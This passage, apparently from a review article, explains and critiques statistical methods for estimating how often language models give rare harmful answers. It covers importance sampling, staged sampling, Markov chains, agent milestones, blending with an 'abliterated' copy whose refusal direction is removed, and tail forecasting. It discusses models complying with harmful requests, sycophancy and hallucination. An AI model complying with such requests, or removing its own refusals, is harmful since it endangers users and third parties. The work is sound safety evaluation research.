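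The strength of the steering, the mixing share and the switching point all need values. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the candidate closest to the ideal proposal:

1. Generate answers to a tenth of the queries, choosing the settings at random for each answer.
2. Have the judge label the answers and keep the harmful ones.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the random mix of settings. The weighted collection then approximates the original model's own harmful answers.
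4. For every candidate setting, compute the log of the probability that it gives each answer in the collection, and choose the setting with the highest weighted average.

Step 4 needs no new answers. The logarithm heavily penalises a candidate that almost never gives one of the collected answers, but it can't penalise a candidate for missing answers that step 1 didn't find. The method also selects one proposal for all the queries, which may work badly for some of them.

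### How close the estimates come

Angell and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful queries from the benchmark StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak (a disguise meant to get past safety training). A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.75 as harmful. For each query, they compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal answers with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 plain ones. The two were close for most queries. They report matching the plain estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimating probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 answers. For every model, the tuned proposal had a lower error than versions with other steering strengths.

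The saving in computing time is smaller than it looks, because mixing requires running both models on each token and tuning requires additional answers.

The reference values are also noisy. For a query with 10 harmful answers in 10,000, the 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.048 to 0.18 percent, though a footnote has the wrong exponent and gives the upper bound as 0.018 percent. For a query with one harmful answer in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.00025 to 0.056 percent, a 220-fold range, so agreement at that level is weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison also leaves out queries with no harmful answer among the 10,000. A query with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 is therefore included only if plain sampling found a harmful answer, and its reference value is at least five times too high. The evidence is strongest for rates of 0.1 percent and above.

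The second test covered sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination, with 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour. These results show that the method works beyond refusals, but 20 questions per trait are too few to show how many samples it saves in general.

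Liu and colleagues got much worse results when they used the method as a baseline for their own. With 1,024 answers per run, its average estimates for Llama-3.1-8B missed a 10,000-sample reference by 31, 44 and 129 percent in three categories of harmful request. But the proposal gave harmful answers only 2.3, 1.9 and 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent for the original model. It lowered the rate in two categories and barely raised it in the third, so the tuning had probably failed. Plain sampling would have had typical errors of about 19, 16 and 62 percent in a single run. The test suggests that the method depends on its tuning, but it is poor evidence about how a well-tuned proposal would perform.

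Yang and colleagues instead build the proposal by training the model to make the behaviour more likely while penalising drift from the original. The training uses a stand-in signal, such as the probability of a command that the behaviour requires, so it needs no examples of the behaviour itself. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently. For events defined by the presence of certain tokens, with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 answers per event from GPT-2 Small, a very small model, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of 16 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

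### Ten thousand answers to the same query

The plain samples that Angell and colleagues collected as a reference are a finding in themselves. They compared one greedy answer per query with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.0:

| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
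| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, not the rate of harmful answers. A query with one harmful answer counts the same as a query with 5,000, and the share can only grow as the evaluator samples more. It is relevant to a user who can ask again many times. A few judge errors could also inflate it. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, about 63 percent of queries would be counted even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9 percent suggests that the judge's false alarms are rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

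Small changes of wording moved the per-prompt probabilities a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of 309 of the queries and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability was below 1 in a million in the original wording and 19 percent in the worst paraphrase. They then drew 100 new plain answers for each of 100 queries. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original queries and 61 percent of the worst paraphrases. Because these answers were new, luck in picking the worst paraphrase can't explain the increase. (Angell and colleagues also use the per-query estimates to forecast the risk on unseen queries.)

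### When the proposal misses part of the behaviour

The most serious failure of importance sampling gives no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the model invents books and court cases equally often, 0.05 percent of the time each, but the proposal invents books 20 percent of the time and court cases only 0.001 percent. In 500 answers there will be about 100 invented books, each with a weight of 0.0025, and almost certainly no court cases. The estimate will be about 0.05 percent, half the true rate of 0.1 percent, with an apparent relative error of about 9 percent.

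The estimate is still unbiased. In about one study in 200, the proposal invents a court case, which has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 10 percent, 100 times the true rate. Averaging over all studies gives the right answer, but an evaluator runs one study. The table compares the proposals, with 500 answers each:

| Proposal | Invents books | Invents cases | True relative error | Typical estimate | Typical effective sample size |
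|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 141% | 0% | – |
| Balanced | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0.10% | 100 |
| Lopsided | 18% | 2% | 16% | 0.10% | 36 |
| Blind to court cases | 20% | 0.001% | 707% | 0.05% | 100 |

The last proposal is far worse than plain sampling, although it produces the behaviour hundreds of times as often.

Liu and colleagues show the same failure in a small model that writes children's stories. They used Angell and colleagues' method to build a proposal for toxic stories, then lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the same samples. The estimate was 3 percent off under the original definition and 58 percent too low under the widest one, because the proposal rarely produced the milder stories that now counted.

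Some of the smallest published estimates may be too low. For one query, Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion, from at most 1,000 answers. A proposal that missed the model's most likely harmful answers could easily produce an estimate this small, and plain sampling can't check it.

A proposal that misses some forms of a behaviour can create an apparent difference between models. If models A and B invent sources equally often, but A's proposal covers both kinds of invention and B's covers only books, A will seem to invent sources twice as often as B.

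### Checking a proposal

The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted cases would be as informative as the ones collected:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢhᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢhᵢ)²

The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the effective sample size, so an effective sample size of 100 gives an error of 10 percent and 36 gives 17 percent. The largest weight's share of the total weight is a similar check. In Liu and colleagues' test on Llama, the effective sample sizes were between 1 and 6, where 1 means that essentially the whole estimate comes from one answer.

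A low effective sample size is good evidence of a problem, but a high one is weak evidence of accuracy, because both checks use only answers sampled from the proposal. The proposal that misses court cases has the same effective sample size as the balanced one. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests on the story model, 45 percent of the proposal's stories were toxic and the effective sample size was 747, which implies a relative error of about 4 percent. But over 40 runs of 14,336 stories, the standard deviation of the estimates was three times the true probability, which is larger than plain sampling would give with as many stories.

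The weights of all answers, harmful or not, should average 1, but checking this doesn't help either, because missing the court cases changes the expected average by only 0.0005.

More useful checks include answers from outside the proposal being checked. An evaluator can build several proposals, for example by steering, prompting and fine-tuning. If their estimates disagree by more than their errors, the highest is usually closest to the truth, because a proposal that misses part of the behaviour typically gives too low an estimate. Agreement is less conclusive, since all the proposals may miss the same answers.

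The evaluator can also draw some plain answers and compute the weight each harmful one would have under the proposal. With 5,000 plain answers, the chance of finding at least one with an invented court case is 92 percent, and that answer's weight of 50 would reveal the problem. This still takes far fewer answers than plain sampling alone, but it becomes impractical when the behaviour is much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

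### Access and judge errors

Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, both to steer it and to compute the probability of each answer. Developers have the weights of their own models, but outside evaluators usually don't, and commercial services reveal at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. For a reasoning model, the importance weight must also include every token of the hidden reasoning, and importance weights vary more as the text gets longer. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and to conversations of several turns, but they tested neither extension.

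Importance sampling also magnifies a judge's false positives. In the worked example with a 20 percent proposal, a real case has a weight of 0.005, while a harmless answer has a weight of 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. One harmless answer that the judge wrongly flags therefore counts as much as 250 real cases. In a study of 500 answers, it would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.35 percent. Human reviewers should check every flagged answer with a large weight.

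### Searching over prompts instead

Angell and colleagues sample different answers to a fixed prompt. In the earlier *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and used temperature 0, so each prompt had one answer. They estimated how often a random prompt would make the model choose a particular next token. This is a population rate, and the proposal is a different distribution of prompts.

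They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of capital letters or of Spanish words. For each kind, they picked up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured on 4.3 billion prompts. They compared two families of methods and allowed each method about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

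The importance-sampling methods search for prompts that produce the target token. One method finds which tokens at each position in the prompt would most raise the target's score, and samples them more often. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring prompts that give the target a high score, so it can pick up effects that depend on several tokens together.

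The extrapolation methods don't need a prompt that produces the rare behaviour. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The other splits the model's final internal activity on each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

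Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate that is about 4 times too low or 11 times too high scores roughly 1.5. The average scores were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
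| Importance sampling, position by position | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both importance-sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods at every model size, and the random walk did best on the largest model. But many of the raw estimates were exactly 0, which this formula can't score, so Wu and Hilton first passed each method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator with a new model would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested the methods without this step. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero, while the recombination method gave overestimates. Which method ranked best depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. The true values for the rarest tokens are also uncertain,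 because 4.3 billion prompts yield only about four cases of a 1-in-a-billion token.

In principle, extrapolation can estimate some probabilities that importance sampling cannot. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the research group behind the 2024 paper, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. No feasible search can find an input that produces a given code, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as 0. Treating the codes as random gives the probability immediately.

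Neither family of methods is ready for real prompts. Importance sampling over prompts needs the probability of each prompt under the original distribution. Wu and Hilton could compute this because they drew every token independently, but nobody can compute it for the requests users actually send.

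## Staged sampling and extrapolation for rare behaviours

The accuracy of importance sampling depends on its proposal distribution. To estimate rates too small for plain sampling, an evaluator can instead split the rare event into likelier steps and multiply their conditional probabilities, or measure the behaviour where it is common and extrapolate to where it is rare.

### Multiplying likelier steps

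Suppose a judge scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 10, and 9 or more counts as harmful. If 10 percent of a model's answers score at least 3, 10 percent of those score at least 6, and 10 percent of those score at least 9, the harmful rate is 0.1 percent:

P(≥ 9) = P(≥ 3) × P(≥ 6, given ≥ 3) × P(≥ 9, given ≥ 6)

With N independent answers at each step, the squared relative errors of the steps roughly add:

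relative error² ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(N·pₖ)

For three steps of 10 percent with 1,000 answers each, the squared relative errors sum to 27/1,000, so the relative error of the estimate is 16 percent. Plain sampling with the same 3,000 answers has a relative error of 58 percent. The advantage grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. For a probability of one in a million, split into six steps of 10 percent, a relative error of 10 percent takes about 32,000 answers, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

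That is the best case, because the second step needs 1,000 independent answers that already score at least 3, and the evaluator can't just ask the model for those. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which Parulekar and Liu use on language models, builds the second batch from the first. It sets the first level from the scores, for example so that the top tenth of answers lie above it, then discards the answers below and copies the survivors until there are N again. It changes each copy at random, under a rule that keeps it above the level, and repeats with a higher level. Copies of the same survivor are clustered, not independent, so the real error is larger than the formula gives.

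### Splitting partial answers

A model writes its answer in order, so an evaluator can also copy and discard answers while the model is still writing. Liu and colleagues adapted a technique from physics simulations, weighted ensemble sampling:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every answer by a few tokens.
3. Sort the partial answers into bins, so that those in one bin have similar prospects of ending in the behaviour.
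4. Give every bin about the same number of answers by copying some and dropping others at random, and divide the bin's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that show the behaviour.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers have promising openings, meaning ones that seem likely to lead to harm. Resampling 500 openings from the promising group and 500 from the rest gives each promising opening a weight of 0.0001 and each of the others 0.0019. If 10 of the promising openings lead to harmful answers and none of the others do, the estimated rate of harm is 0.1 percent. This estimate is based on 10 harmful answers, whereas plain sampling of 1,000 answers would produce about one at that rate.

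The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because the original model writes every token and each bin keeps its total weight, but poor bins make it less precise. In a small story-writing model, for one toxic event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best bins matched the precision of plain sampling with about half as many stories. They grouped early text by the model's internal activity and later text by the judge's score. Using only the judge's score of the unfinished story took 2.6 times as many stories as plain sampling, probably because a story that turns toxic often starts like any other. Random bins took more than five times as many as plain sampling.

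In the Llama-3.1-8B test, the weighted ensemble estimates, averaged over five runs, missed by 14, 16 and 26 percent in the three categories of harmful request. Importance sampling with a badly tuned proposal missed by 31 to 129 percent in the same test. The average of five plain runs of the same size would typically miss by about 9, 7 and 28 percent, so the weighted ensemble did not beat plain sampling. Its clearest advantage appears when the definition of the behaviour changes after sampling. In the story test with a widened definition of toxicity, reused importance samples gave an estimate 58 percent too low, while the weighted ensemble versions based on internal activity were off by 1 to 2 percent.

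*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) also steers the writing. At each token, a guide estimates how likely the text so far is to end in the target behaviour, and the method favours continuations that raise this estimate. The guide learns from samples, so it cannot learn about a behaviour that never appears in them. In the Llama test, this method found no harmful answer in the rarest category and returned an estimate of 0. Levels can get around this problem by letting a guide learn from mild versions of the behaviour before severe ones. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, 2026) combines levels with such a guide.

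### A random walk through whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, a random walk in which each answer is a changed version of the one before:

1. Cut the current answer off at a random point.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. If the new answer's score is at least as high, keep it. If it is lower by d, keep it with probability e^(−bd), and otherwise return to the old answer.

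The bias b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. In the long run, the chain visits each answer in proportion to the model's own probability for it times e^(b × score). Dividing the visit frequencies by e^(b × score) recovers the relative probabilities of answers within one chain. Chains with neighbouring biases visit overlapping scores, and this overlap can be used to put their probabilities on a common scale. A series of chains can therefore cover the range from ordinary answers to very rare ones.

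Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read, as scored by a readability index based on word and sentence length. They used about 400 million tokens for the chains and about as many for plain sampling. With the chains, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below those that plain sampling could reach. The hardest texts were often long repetitions of a syllable such as "ru", which were fairly probable under the model although children's stories contain nothing like them.

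A chain that has not run long enough gives a wrong estimate, so Dorman and colleagues dropped the first tenth of each chain and all samples from any bias at which separate chains disagreed. Even so, doubling the number of steps changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their own size, so those are reliable only to the order of magnitude. The chain also needs a score that rises gradually to guide it towards the behaviour. If a judge gives only yes or no, and nearly always no, the evaluator has to find a graded substitute that tracks the behaviour.

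The same idea works on prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random vectors into strings of tokens, send the strings to a model at temperature 0 and score how long or repetitive the answers are. They then keep the vectors with the worst answers, vary them slightly and repeat. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and they ran it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 answers. With so few answers, estimates are imprecise. Even in the best case, two steps of 100 answers would estimate the probability of a 1 percent event with a relative error of 42 percent. The token strings are unlikely to resemble what users write, and Eshra and colleagues present the results as controlled comparisons, not as rates to expect in deployment.

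### Milestones for agents

Agent tasks often involve several steps. In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024, the evaluator divides a task into ordered milestones and runs the agent a few times from a prepared state at each one. The product of the success rates estimates the chance of completing the whole task.

The method can support a very strong claim from a few failures. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. Under the assumptions in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the chance of passing all four in a row is below 0.006 percent with 97.5 percent confidence. Forty failed runs from the start of the task would only show that the chance is below 8.8 percent.

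The difference comes entirely from the assumptions, and they often fail. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues found that the method has a lower variance than plain sampling but underestimates the true success rate on many real-world tasks, which they attribute to its "constraining assumptions". Two of these can push the estimate down:

- Every success must pass every milestone in the prescribed order. If the agent can skip a step or find another route, the product leaves those successes out.
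- Success at one step must not predict success at the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides every step. If 10 percent of runs pass both of two milestones and the rest pass neither, each milestone has a success rate of 10 percent and their product is 1 percent, a tenth of the true rate.

The estimate can instead be too high if the prepared states are tidier than what the agent would have left behind. Underestimation can also distort a comparison between two models, because the product underestimates the rate more for a model that is better at finding shortcuts than for one that follows the expected route.

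Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, did worse. A human expert guides the agent by choosing among N candidate actions, and a weighting factor then discounts the result for the help. Højmark and colleagues found that the method severely underestimated the chance of success on every task, and traced the error to this factor. For example, a discount of 1/N for each choice is right only when exactly one of the N candidates could have led to success. Over ten steps with four candidates each, this discount gives a chance of about one in a million, but if two of the four would have worked each time, the true chance is about one in a thousand.

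Even a correct product of milestone probabilities gives the chance of success in only a single attempt. For the agent that failed all 40 runs, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many tries at individual milestones it could make before the upper limit on its chance of finishing exceeded 1 percent. They found that it could make at least 169 tries if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

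### Extrapolating from a more compliant model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, estimate how often Qwen 3 4B complies with harmful requests by using an "abliterated" copy of it, from which the internal direction behind refusals is missing. At every token, they blend the two models' scores:

blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × abliterated score

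The blend is the compliant copy at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, once the rate is below 50 percent. Their procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, with ten answers at each step, until at least half the answers comply. It then moves back up with 13 to 100 answers per step and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the rates and extends it to α = 1.

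Pernice and Aranguri's claim of 30 times fewer runs is about how well their method ranks prompts, not the error of its estimated rates. They took harmful prompts that the model never complied with in 100 answers and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their estimates separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. Each blended answer requires running two models, so the reduction in computation is closer to 15 times. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled directly from the abliterated copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep the weights even.

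The line may not stay straight, and even a small bend can greatly change the extrapolated rate. Suppose the compliance rates are 30, 10 and 3 percent at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The line reaches 0.1 percent at α = 1. If the true slope doubles after 0.7, the rate there is 0.003 percent, and if it halves, the rate is 0.5 percent. With 100 answers per step, the evaluator would expect one compliant answer at 0.8 and fewer after that, which is too few to detect a bend. The stopping rule also biases the estimate upward. A step with a true rate of 0.3 percent either drops out of the fit or enters it as at least 1 percent, which flattens the line.

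### From tested queries to deployment

All these rates concern chosen prompts or a chosen collection of them, but users may send a query that is worse than any the evaluator tried. Let F be the share of queries whose per-prompt probability is at or below some threshold. If deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution, all n of them stay at or below it with probability Fⁿ, so

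P(the worst of n queries exceeds the threshold) = 1 − Fⁿ

If one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, 100 queries have a 9.5 percent chance of including one, and 10,000 queries almost certainly include one. When no tested query exceeds the threshold, the observed F is 1 and the formula predicts no risk at any n, which is too optimistic. After 1,000 tested queries without a case, up to 0.3 percent of queries could still exceed the threshold by the rule of three. At that rate, another 1,000 queries would have a 95 percent chance of including one.

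Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, fill this gap by extrapolating the upper tail of the observed probabilities. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). For many distributions, extreme-value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at the top end. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it, so −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, suppose the top 1 percent of 1,000 tested queries starts at p = 0.1 percent and the top 0.1 percent starts at 1 percent. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and two more such falls give a p of about 13 percent for the worst of 100,000 queries.

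They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries per substance. Using 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler bell-curve model. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

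In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This probability takes a single pass through the model to compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query, and the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Sampling also brings back the winner's curse. If 1,000 queries all had a true probability of 1 percent, and each was sampled 100 times, the highest estimate would be about 5 or 6 percent.

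Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates in place of the fixed sentence. They estimated F from a random 30 percent of their 7,725 paraphrases and forecast the worst case among the other 70 percent. The forecasts were close at several thresholds, but the test was easy. Nearly every query had paraphrases in both parts, so the second part mostly contained new wordings of queries from the first. It was also only 2.3 times as large. The same estimator supplied both the forecast and the outcome, so the comparison would not reveal a consistent error in it.

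Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and in their tests the evaluation and deployment queries always came from the same source. A developer can approximate this match by drawing evaluation queries from past usage or a small beta test, but attackers change their queries in response to the model.

### What an evaluator can check

| Method | Main assumption | Possible check |
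|---|---|---|
| Splitting partial answers | The bins separate promising openings from others (this affects precision, not bias) | Repeat the whole run and compare the estimates |
| Markov chain | The chains have run long enough | Compare separate chains, then double the number of steps |
| Milestones | Every success passes every milestone in order, and the steps are unrelated | Run an easier task from start to finish and read the successful runs |
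| Blending two models | The trend stays straight up to the original model | Compare with plain sampling on prompts with rates near 0.1 percent |
| Tail forecast | Deployment queries come from the tested distribution, and its tail keeps its shape | Hold out some tested queries to check the shape, and check the queries themselves after release |

The two extrapolation methods are the hardest to check, because agreement at 0.1 percent doesn't show that the trend continues to one in a million. For splitting and Markov chains, repeated runs can agree because they all missed the same rare route to the behaviour. Plain sampling still gives an upper limit, by the rule of three, and estimates from every method must be consistent with it.
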